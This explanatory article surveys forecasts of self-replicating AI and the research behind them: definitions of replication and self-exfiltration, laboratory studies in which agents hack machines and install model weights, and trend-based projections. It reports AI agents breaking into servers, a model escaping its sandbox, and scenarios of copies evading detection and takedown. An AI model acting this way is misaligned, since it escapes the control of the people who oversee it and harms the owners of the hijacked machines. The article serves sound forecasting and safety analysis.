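# Forecasts of self-replicating AI by the late 2020s, and the record of earlier AI predictions

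## What "autonomous replication" means in these forecasts

Self-replicating AI is AI that can set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves for decades, but since 2023 AI company leaders and researchers have predicted systems that can also plan, write code, pay for their own computers and work around obstacles that nobody prepared them for. Most of the predicted dates fall between 2025 and 2028. The predictions are hard to compare because people use "replicate" for anything from copying a file into the same folder to spreading across the internet while defenders try to stop it.

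### What there is to copy

The systems in these forecasts are large language models. Training such a model produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model called Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights fill about 119 gigabytes. Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, requires processors with enough memory to hold the weights. This model needs two H100 data-centre chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent from a cloud company.

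A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model together with a program, called the scaffold, that turns the text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how they interact. The scaffold sends the model a goal and the types of action available, and the model writes an action, such as a computer command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text the model sees, and the model writes its next action. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the weights can copy them like any other file.

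Whether an agent can easily get the file of its own weights depends on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, agents fetched them from Hugging Face, a public website for models, though nobody had suggested it. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers, and customers send text in and get text back, so an agent running on a closed model would first have to steal its weights from the company.

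### Replication, ARA and self-exfiltration

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, and that the copy can do the same. The second condition distinguishes a chain of copies from a single transfer. "Without human help" means that no person carries out any of the steps or repairs one that fails. The system can still depend on outside resources, such as a server rented from a cloud company. Organisms have similar dependencies. Hintze notes that none is known to reproduce entirely by its own means: viruses borrow the machinery of a host cell, and humans need a mate.

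Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, is a wider term. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Kinniment and colleagues defined it in 2023 by four things that a system must be able to do on its own:

- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
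- notice that an approach is failing and switch to another.

A system has ARA "to the extent" that it can do all of these, so the term allows for degrees. METR deliberately excluded the ability to get the weights out of a company. It wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen the weights, when the difficulty of getting them out no longer protects anyone.

That missing ability is called self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights off the computers of the company that holds them. Jan Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, argued in September 2023 on his site *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that developers need to measure it. His rule of thumb, reproduced in the forum post *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, is that a company controls a model if the model runs on the company's servers. Once the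 model runs elsewhere, the company can only contact whoever administers the machines, and is unlikely to find every backup. A model can self-exfiltrate without replicating, for example if the copied weights sit unused on a stranger's disk.

The UK government's AI Security Institute divided the problem differently in April 2025. For *RepliBench*, a set of tests, its researchers used a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an event to everything it requires. They identified four abilities. The system must obtain its weights, for example by getting them past security measures. It must obtain computing power or the money to pay for it, which can mean signing up with a cloud company or passing an identity check. It must replicate onto the new machines, and it must persist there, keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods.

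The METR and AI Security Institute lists overlap but differ. METR's list omits theft of the weights and does not separately require survival after discovery, while the institute's has no heading for changing a failed strategy. A system could therefore have ARA by METR's definition and still lose every copy once a competent administrator searched for them. Forecasters who use "ARA" and "self-replication" as synonyms obscure this difference.

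### Four claims under one word

When people say that AI can replicate, or soon will, they may be making any of four claims:

1. An AI system can do the separate steps.
2. It can do the whole sequence in one run, in a laboratory.
3. It can keep spreading on the open internet against takedown, that is, while people find its machines and accounts and shut them off.
4. This has happened.

*RepliBench* tests only the separate steps. According to the AI Security Institute, a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all may still not manage the sequence. Suppose that replication takes eight steps, the number of milestones Air and colleagues tracked, and that an agent passes each one nine times in ten. If the failures are independent, the agent completes all eight in 43 per cent of its attempts. Retries would raise that figure. Long runs lower it, because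 a model can take in only so much text at once, and in these experiments exceeding that limit was a typical reason for late failures.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence and conclude that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". That is fair for the laboratory, but it does not show that an AI could survive in the wild. Their agents were given the name of the machine to attack, and each target had a single easy flaw, no defensive software and the expensive processors that the copy would need. The researchers think the main bottleneck on the real internet is probably finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and exploitable, which they did not test.

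Whether an AI has replicated outside a test is a historical question, and an escape alone does not show that one has. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exploited real vulnerabilities and got out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, but moved no weights and made no copy. One commenter in a 2026 forum thread titled *But have the weights left the server* knew of no disclosure that OpenAI had suffered a breach of its weights by anyone, including its own models. This is weak evidence that no breach has occurred, since one may go unnoticed or unreported. Even a confirmed case of replication would not show that a system can withstand takedown, because a copy counts even if an administrator deletes it after an hour.

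### Being able to, and tending to

All of this concerns what a system can do when told to, and most tests deliberately leave out whether it would do so unasked. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability, so when an agent in the METR experiments wrote that it could not complete a task, the human overseer replaced the sentence with a promise to make a plan and let the agent carry on. Air and colleagues let refusals stand but excluded them from their success rates, which raised one model's rate from 7 per cent (9 of all 124 runs) to 19 per cent (9 of the 47 runs in which it complied).

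The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mixes the ability to self-replicate with the tendency to do so. It defines self-replication as models making new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but the scores under that heading come from *RepliBench*, where agents work on tasks that the testers set. Rising scores are evidence about ability, but not about how often a model would try to replicate itself.

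### Copies and successors

Some forecasts concern AI that builds a better AI. These often appear in the same paragraph as forecasts of replication, but they are different predictions. Copying a weight file is cheap, and the copy has exactly the same abilities as the original. Training a new model is expensive, and the result may be better or worse. Hintze tried a modest version of this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest pre-trained models available. He trained a fresh network on about two billion tokens (word fragments) of text that the parent model had generated, which took about two days on a rented H200 chip. On a set of benchmarks, the new network beat random guessing by about a third as much as its parent did.

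Self-replication and self-improvement can each happen without the other. A company's model could do most of the work on the next model while every file stays in the company's own data centre, and an escaped model could copy itself a thousand times without improving. METR's definition of ARA includes self-improvement, but Kinniment and colleagues mention training more advanced successors only as something a population of copies might do later.

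Hintze's smallest models also show that a "self-replicating language model" may be able to do nothing except replicate. One of them, with about 1.2 million parameters, outputs a 1,791-byte program. When a sandbox runs the program, it trains a new network to output the same program. The lineage lasted for as many generations as Hintze followed it.

### Hard cases

*SOCK*, a benchmark by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), counts an agent as self-replicating even if it only copies files within one machine. Its levels begin with duplicating a file in the current folder and go on to starting a new process, copying to a neighbouring container, copying to a remote machine and spreading across networks, with a top level for advanced mechanisms that span several systems. Raizada and colleagues grant that a copy on a sibling machine is "substantially more complex and risk-relevant". The bottom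 level does not meet the definition given above, because switching off the one machine would stop every copy. Containers are a doubtful case, because a container is a sealed compartment that behaves like a separate computer but may share hardware with its neighbours. None of the five *SOCK* tasks goes beyond containers. Air and colleagues also did most of their work in containers, then repeated the chain on four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India to show that it did not depend on containers.

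An agent that copies only its prompt and scaffold and keeps calling a company's model is harder to classify. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, the text files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the 119 gigabytes mentioned earlier. An agent could copy those files to a rented server and start the software there, creating a second agent that can do the same. This is not ARA by METR's definition, because no weights have moved. By Leike's rule, the company still has control because the model runs on its servers and it can close the account, provided it can identify that account among all the others. It seems most accurate to say the agent has replicated but the model has not. A forecast about "AI agents" could come true this way well before a forecast about weights.

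Some tests ask a large model to install a smaller one. In 2023 METR asked agents running on GPT-4 to set up GPT-J, a much weaker open model, on a cloud server. Air and colleagues had two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, break into a machine and install Qwen there, because neither could reach its own weights. These tests measure installation skills, which replication needs, but they are not self-replication, because the model installed is a different one. The difference matters in practice because the weaker model would have to make any further copies, at its own lower success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 left a working Qwen model behind in 81 per cent of the runs in which it complied, while Qwen, starting from the same position, did so in 19 per cent.

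A worm that a person launches is the case most likely to cause disagreement about whether a forecast came true. Air and colleagues gave one instruction to one agent, and each copy then attacked the next machine without human intervention until the researchers stopped the run after three hops. If a criminal did this on the internet, it would satisfy a forecast that AI will spread without human help, but not a forecast that AI will escape on its own initiative, because the model would only have followed instructions. An older kind of "AI worm" is a piece of malicious text that replicates by passing from one AI-powered application to the next, while the models stay where they are.

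### What a complete forecast states

These cases suggest that a forecast can be checked only if it specifies the system, the ability, the conditions, the deadline and the probability. "AI will soon be able to copy itself" specifies almost none of these. An invented forecast that specifies all five might read, "There is a 20 per cent probability that, by 31 December 2028, an agent running on an open-weight model will have copied its weights and scaffold to at least 100 computers whose owners did not agree, with some copies still running 30 days after the first public report."

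Even this forecast needs a resolution criterion, the stated rule for deciding whether it came true. Someone has to count the computers, and the rule has to specify whether a worm written by a human qualifies. It also matters whether the forecast uses "will" or "will be able to", because an ability, unlike an event, may exist for years without leaving a record. A forecast of ability can be confirmed only if somebody runs a suitable test.

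The probability needs a basis, such as the base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 3 of 20 comparable predictions had come true on time, the base rate would be 15 per cent, though people may reasonably disagree about which predictions are comparable. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 per cent chance, about one in five of them happens. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so if the invented worm did appear in 2028, that alone would not show that 20 per cent had been the wrong number.

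## Who predicted self-replicating AI, and for when

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI models close to replicating on their own could arrive "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". Other forecasters have since named dates between mid-2026 and September 2027, and in October 2026 Anthropic published a forecast for the end of that year. The dates are close together, but the forecasters were predicting different things. They also mostly wrote "could" or "might" instead of giving probabilities, which would have been more useful.

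### Amodei's interview of April 2024

Klein had asked about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of virus laboratories. In the transcript, which a blog posted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei placed Anthropic at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 when it substantially increased the risk of biological or computer attacks. Anthropic had not finished defining ASL-4, so Klein asked Amodei what he had in mind for it.

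Amodei said that, for misuse, ASL-4 meant models that could greatly strengthen a state such as North Korea, China or Russia militarily. For autonomy, it meant models that by various measures were "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild". He was describing a level two steps above the one where he had just placed his own company, so the quotation is not a claim about the models of 2024, though it can read like one out of context. He also told Klein that there was no "clear and present danger" yet.

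A little later, Klein asked Amodei to guess how far off the levels were. Amodei thought ASL-3 could easily arrive in 2024 or 2025 and ASL-4 could arrive between 2025 and 2028, but added that he could be wrong.

Headlines left out some of this. One headline, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's repost *Anthropic CEO says that by next year AI models could be able…* (2024), presents the first year of a four-year range as the whole forecast and changes "pretty close to being able" to "able".

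Even when quoted correctly, Amodei's forecast is only loosely about replication. A model could reach the level he described and still fall slightly short of replicating. He also did not say whether a model had to qualify on both misuse and autonomy. If misuse alone were enough, a model that helped an army design weapons could fulfill the forecast without copying itself.

### What happened to the threshold

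Amodei's forecast gave a date for reaching a level defined in a company policy, so it depends partly on what the company did with that policy. A threshold in such a policy is an ability that, once tests find it in a model, obliges the company to add safeguards or stop building larger models. Amodei explained the purpose to Klein, arguing that hardly anyone will give up a commercial or military advantage because of a line on a graph, but an industry might agree to hold back once somebody has demonstrated a specific danger. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all ranked self-replication without human help among the most serious abilities in their early policies.

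By 2026, two of the three companies had downgraded replication in their safety policies. Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger its strictest safeguards, and OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic, according to Live in the Future, a website that presented the policy changes alongside the results of replication tests. The practical difference is large because a company can study a research topic for years without having to act on any result.

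The website's writer thinks that companies removed guardrails as AI became more capable, citing experiments by Air and colleagues in which the best success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. Even if the dates match, they do not explain why the companies acted. A company might drop a threshold because its models are about to cross it, or because it has concluded that replication is a worse warning sign than, say, the ability to automate AI research.

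In 2024, an observer could expect Anthropic to announce one day that a model had met the autonomy part of ASL-4, and could use that announcement to judge the 2024 forecast. If replication no longer triggers any requirement, the company doesn't have to make the announcement, and someone else has to decide what "pretty close" means.

The old threshold would not have covered every danger, because a company's policy applies only to its own models. Anthropic's forecast of October 2026 is about small open-weight models, most of which other companies publish.

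### Two scenarios written in 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In the story's January 2027 entry, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if its model Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive and replicate, it "might be able to do so". This would involve planning and carrying out break-ins to AI servers, installing copies of itself, evading detection, and using the hidden base to pursue other goals.

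This is a stronger ability than the one Amodei described, since it includes hiding from defenders. The forecasters say it is doubtful how well Agent-2 would do as the weeks went by, and that the team's results show only what the model can do, not whether it would want to.

AI 2027 considers its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because from 2027 AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, which makes everything harder to extrapolate. The Agent-2 passage is set in January 2027, just after that cutoff. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the single most likely year forecast for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later.

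The modal year is the most likely single year, while the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 25 per cent to 2027, less to every other year, and 10 per cent to all the years before 2027 combined. The modal year is then 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the event will happen later. Readers who take the title as a deadline have therefore misread it, though it is easy to misread that way.

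Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, recommended the scenario on its web page as a way of noticing important questions. He also wrote that "nobody has a crystal ball", so it is hard to count him as a supporter of the January 2027 date.

A more drastic version followed in May 2025, in Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*. In this scenario, in early 2026 developers build the first AI capable of replicating over the cloud. About six months later, somebody releases a capable enough model for anyone to download. People give copies some cryptocurrency and tell them to earn money or spread. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026, about a million in early 2027, and 1.7 million by the middle of that year.

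The percentages in the scenario are shares of the imagined population (70 per cent of the rogue AIs work for money, 3 per cent are destructive), not probabilities that any of it will happen. Ånestrand also counts an AI as rogue when it still follows the instructions of the person who launched it, as long as nobody can control it any more. Much of his first wave is therefore the case of the worm that a human starts, on a very large scale.

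### Three forecasts from autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei gave a much stronger warning than in 2024, when he had spoken of models that were close to surviving in the wild. He suggested that AI might gain the ability to take over "the entire internet" through a lasting botnet, and that this could happen in twelve months or less, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under common control.

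It is unclear what would count as "the entire internet". In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet with no AI in it, in an attack that cut off Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites for many users in the United States and Europe. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* describes that attack as having broken "much of the internet". An AI botnet that did as much damage would be serious but would fall far short of what Amodei described.

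On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a post on how such a botnet might begin. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the post's title as "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter". The forecast concerns models with up to about 30 billion parameters, the learned numbers in the weight file. Based on past gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic projected that a model of this size could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026.

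News organisations then reported that forecast in noticeably different strengths:

- In WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026), small models "could match this capability level" by the end of the year. The level is that of GLM-5.2, a far larger open-weight model, in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.
- In The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, small models "would be able to autonomously replicate" by then.
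- In The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, models could become capable of replicating "across the internet".

The first wording is the weakest claim and best fits the fuller account in Tom's Hardware. Matching GLM-5.2 would mean completing a sequence across eight emulated devices that were deliberately left vulnerable. GLM-5.2 was also installing a much smaller model on those devices while it ran elsewhere. A small model could do as well and still be unable to spread across real networks. Anthropic acknowledged part of this gap, noting that its experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres (RTTNews, *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate*, 2026).

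The post contains two more predictions, neither with a firm date. According to WAM, small models that actually spread their own weights would "potentially" follow soon after the end of 2026. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as expecting "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control. Anthropic said this prediction went beyond its experiments.

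Anthropic expects the first replicators to be slow and to run on badly secured devices, and regards them as an early sign of faster ones. If small models reach the level at the end of December, Amodei's date leaves only about nine months for slow replicators to appear "soon after", for faster ones to follow, and for a takeover of the internet. The two statements are compatible, but only if every stage goes quickly.

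Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which evaluates AI models for AI laboratories, safety organisations and governments. He told Engadget that Anthropic's date was "maybe a little earlier" than his own, which was "more like summer of next year", meaning 2027. His date was for when he would be "really worried", which is not quite a forecast of when AI will self-replicate. He also deferred somewhat to Anthropic, since its employees probably know things about the research frontier that he does not.

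### The forecasts in their parts

The table divides the dated statements into the five parts of a complete forecast.

| Forecaster | System | Ability or event | Conditions | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2024 | Future models at ASL-4 | Close to replicating and surviving in the wild | AI keeps improving exponentially | Between 2025 and 2028 | None ("could") |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Agent-2, a fictional company's best model | Able to hack servers, copy itself and evade detection | It escapes and wants to | January 2027 | None for this step ("might") |
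| Ånestrand, May 2025 | A freely downloadable model | About 100,000 instances at large | Somebody releases a capable model | November 2026 | None in the scenario |
| Amodei, September 2026 | "AI" | Able to hijack the entire internet with a lasting botnet | None reported | September 2027 or sooner | None ("might") |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Models of up to about 30 billion parameters | Match GLM-5.2 in simplified replication tests | Small models improve at their past rate | End of 2026 | None ("could") |
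| Canal, October 2026 | Small models | The point at which he would be really worried | None | Summer 2027 | None |

Without probabilities in the last column, it is hard to say how wrong any of these forecasters could be. Amodei's statement that ASL-4 "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028" is consistent with odds of one in ten or nine in ten. Its absence at the end of 2028 would count heavily against him if he was nearly certain it would arrive in that range, but would tell us very little about his judgement if he only meant that it was possible.

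The conditions matter most for Anthropic's forecast. If no small model has reached the level by January 2027, either small models improved more slowly than before, so the condition failed and the forecast was not tested, or they kept improving at the same pace and Anthropic misjudged what that pace implied. Anyone can tell which happened from small models' scores on the Epoch index in the last months of 2026, and it would be unfair to judge the forecast without checking them.

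Anthropic's forecast is also the easiest to check, because testers can repeat a specific test. They could run every model of up to 30 billion parameters released by 31 December through the same simplified network, but they would first have to settle some details, such as how often a model must succeed. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four trials out of five. If a small model did so in only one trial out of twenty, people would disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

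Ånestrand's numbers can be checked only roughly, because nobody counts rogue AIs. But his scenario also included government teams hunting them and a brief public panic, which people would notice. He expected the first wave in mid-2026. In October, the security researcher Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech still told Engadget that self-replicating models were "in the future", so the first wave very probably didn't happen, unless a lot of replication has gone unnoticed.

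Agent-2's ability would be much harder to observe from outside. In the story only the company's safety team finds it, and a real company might keep such a result to itself or never run the test. Amodei's botnet would be obvious if it took over the internet, but he spoke of what AI might be *able* to do. If September 2027 passes without such a botnet, he can say that the ability existed and nobody used it.

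Bailey also questions what would count as self-replication. He calls Anthropic's use of the word "somewhat of a misnomer" because the company relies on sharding, splitting one model across several weak devices that run it together, whereas a traditional worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine. He thinks a real AI botnet would look more like a dropper, a program that gets into a device and then installs other code, and that most machines would hold only a small tool that takes orders from elsewhere in the network.

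The objection affects how copies are counted. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 15 cheap television boxes jointly ran a single model, so only the whole group held a working copy. At that ratio, a network of 15,000 infected boxes would contain at most a thousand copies. It might contain only a handful if a few groups held a model and the other boxes just executed commands, but a newspaper would still report the number of infected boxes.

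The count is also uncertain because agents such as OpenClaw could spread by copying only their text files, a risk that *Personality self-replicators* describes. Such spread would not fulfill Anthropic's forecast, which is about weights. It might fit Amodei's September warning, because he did not specify, at least as reported, what the AI in the botnet has to copy.

### Warnings and doubts without a date

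Warnings about self-replicating AI came before forecasts of when it would arrive. In 2017 DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many others endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for strict control of systems that can replicate or improve themselves. The signatories did not say when such systems would exist.

Several groups that have measured the ability also avoid naming a year. When the AI Security Institute introduced *RepliBench* in April 2025, its researchers found no credible threat of self-replication from the five frontier models they tested, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues, whose experiments came out of Palisade Research, similarly think the trajectory of their results matters more than the present limits, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'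 study finds*. These accounts of progress aren't forecasts because they don't specify an endpoint, and "rapidly" could mean that it is one year away or five.

Most sceptics have not proposed later dates. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, disputed the importance of Anthropic's work, telling reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". One could accept the end-2026 forecast and still agree with him, since a model might pass the test but be only a minor nuisance in practice. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who leads innovation at a business school, similarly called the result of the Palisade experiments "more a worm with a planner attached". Other critics argue that models are too big to move efficiently and could not gather enough computing power to run independently. If they are right, this is a much stronger objection,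 because it would apply to any date in the table.

Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider AI spreading by itself, given the reports of rogue AI activity over the preceding three months, but cautioned against treating the scenario as a prediction. She said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood is unknown and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". This rules out almost nothing, but it may be the most accurate statement anyone made that week, because a precise date with an unknown probability can sound much better informed than it is.

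Bailey comes closest to an unconditional prediction, though he did not give a year. He said of self-replicating models, "I think they're real. I think we'll see them", but would not commit to the form or consequences that Anthropic described.

### Who gains from the warning

Anthropic sells AI models, so when it describes AI as frighteningly powerful, it is also advertising. Martin saw "vendor exaggeration" in the October post. Engadget's reporter asked whether the research was a form of marketing, especially as Anthropic filed to go public so soon afterwards. Anthropic had faced the same accusation earlier in the year, when it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the danger. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* called that episode "a masterful display of AI fearmongering-as-hype".

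Canal thinks it more likely that the companies fear each other's recklessness, since each knows that it and its rivals all have an incentive to build the best model and get it to market first. This is plausible, and it would explain warnings that someone interested only in sales would leave out. Canal is not neutral, however, because his firm's customers include AI laboratories. His explanation is also compatible with the accusation, because people can honestly fear something and still benefit from saying so.

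Klein raised a subtler version of the problem with Amodei in 2024. The heads of most AI companies had told him that their technology might become too powerful for private hands, but they always placed the moment for giving it up in the future, when even more money would be at stake. This reminded him of the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet". On this view, even a sincere warning with a date attached can help a company, because it makes the company sound responsible now and postpones the expensive decision. Amodei replied that Klein was right to be sceptical, and that the best he could offer was to demonstrate specific risks as they appeared.

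A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the evidence for slant, but Anthropic's October post only partly resembles an advertisement. Anthropic reported that small models could not reliably finish the sequence, and estimated that a small model would need more than a day to set itself up on a cheap television box. People with less to gain also did not reject the direction of the forecast. Engadget found broad agreement among the experts it interviewed, including Bailey, a university researcher who has studied worms since the early 2000s, that small models could become able to replicate in the near future. The suspicion of exaggeration applies more to the size of the danger, and to phrases like "the entire internet", than to whether models will become able to replicate.

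Anthropic also has a commercial interest that the talk of share prices misses. The end-2026 forecast is about models that anybody can download, and Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models. Alarm about open-weight models could lead to rules that burden its competitors more than Anthropic. That does not make the alarm unfounded. Canal's firm worked with the safety non-profit FAR.AI on the safeguards that developers build into models, and found that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

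## The argument from measured trends

Most of the dated forecasts rest on test scores. Models score higher every year at a measurable pace, so anyone who knows the score at which a model can replicate can extend the trend and read off a date. Forecasters rarely write the whole argument down, but it needs four premises:

1. General ability rises at a rate that tests can measure.
2. The rate will hold or increase.
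3. A known level of general ability is enough for replication.
4. The system can get the computers and money it needs, and its copies survive.

Whether copies survive depends more on hardware and defenders than on test scores, so no trend line can settle that premise. The other three premises are about models, and there is at least some evidence on each.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI agent's test results as a length of human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has the agent attempt them. Most are software tasks, because these have clear criteria for success and the agent can check its own work. Agents usually complete tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often on longer ones, so METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which that chance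 is 50 per cent. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, the 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80 per cent horizon is only 1 hour 10 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points puts its chance of success on a task of *t* hours at roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/12)^0.6). By this estimate, it would still complete about 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks and 17 per cent of 167-hour tasks.

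The 17 per cent figure goes far beyond METR's evidence. In January 2026 METR published a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. Even with the new set, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose replicating on the open internet would take a skilled person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This number is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real requirement. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

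METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a figure of about four months. METR's older estimate was seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The table applies all three doubling times to Claude Opus 4.6. The last column starts from the model's 80 per cent horizon, which would have to double 7.2 times, and assumes that this horizon grows at the same rate.

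| Doubling time | 167-hour job at 50% success | 167-hour job at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The starting horizon barely affects the forecast date. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, but at a four-month doubling time an error of that size moves the date by only five or six weeks. The choice of doubling time and success rate moves it by more than three years. The length of the job matters less than that choice, but if replication takes 1,000 hours instead of 167, the date is ten months later at a four-month doubling time.

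All of these dates also depend on the assumption that a trend in software tasks with clear answers carries over to self-replication, which may involve skills METR's tasks don't test, such as passing identity checks and hiding from administrators.

### What the Epoch index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of the problems with short tasks by pooling many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. The method rates a benchmark as difficult if only strong models pass it, and rates a model more highly for passing difficult benchmarks. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models and benchmarks link them.

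Epoch's index has no natural zero. Epoch set GPT-5 at 150, and the best models have gained around 15 points a year since 2024. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

Pooling benchmarks into an index doesn't remove their individual faults. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. It also cites evidence that test questions have leaked into training data across widely used benchmarks. An index built from such tests can rise partly because models have seen the questions. General ability has clearly risen a great deal, but the index could plausibly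 be off by a few points, which matters for a forecast with a deadline only months away.

### How Anthropic got to the end of 2026

Anthropic based its October projection on the index, not the time horizon. It used GLM-5.2's ECI score as the threshold because GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in its experiments that completed the simplified replication sequence without help from another model. It then extended the past trend in the scores of models with up to 30 billion parameters. The extended trend reaches the threshold around the end of 2026, which Anthropic offered as a rough estimate.

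The projected time to reach the bar is the gap in points divided by the points gained per year. If small models gain 15 points a year, as the best models do, they will gain 3.3 points in the 80 days between Anthropic's post and New Year. At that rate, an error of one point in the bar would move the projected date by 24 days. Small models may gain faster or slower than this, but a projection over so short a period always depends heavily on the exact values of the two scores.

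The projection also assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's score will have GLM-5.2's abilities, but two models can reach the same average score with different strengths. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about 25 times the forecast's limit. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, described its June release as crossing a threshold he had been watching for. If GLM-5.2 stands out mainly as an agent, a small model could match its general score and still fail at long tasks.

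The bar could instead be too high. The experiments show only that GLM-5.2 was good enough and the weaker open-weight models were not, so the lowest sufficient score could lie anywhere between their scores and GLM-5.2's. A developer could also train a small model specifically to set up software on unfamiliar machines, which would improve its ability to replicate much more than its score on the index.

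Companies have kept releasing cheap models since October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists several from November, including Meta's Muse Ember, meant for repetitive agent tasks, and a lower-cost model whose weights Baidu published. A low price does not prove that a model is small, and neither company claimed in its announcement that a model of up to 30 billion parameters has matched GLM-5.2.

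### Whether the rate will hold

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. It fitted different curves to each measure, such as a straight line and a curve that steepens, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

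The faster rate may not last, because a new technique can raise it temporarily. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. While reinforcement learning took up a small part of the computing budget, developers could multiply the computing used for it several times. Once it takes up a sizeable part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again.

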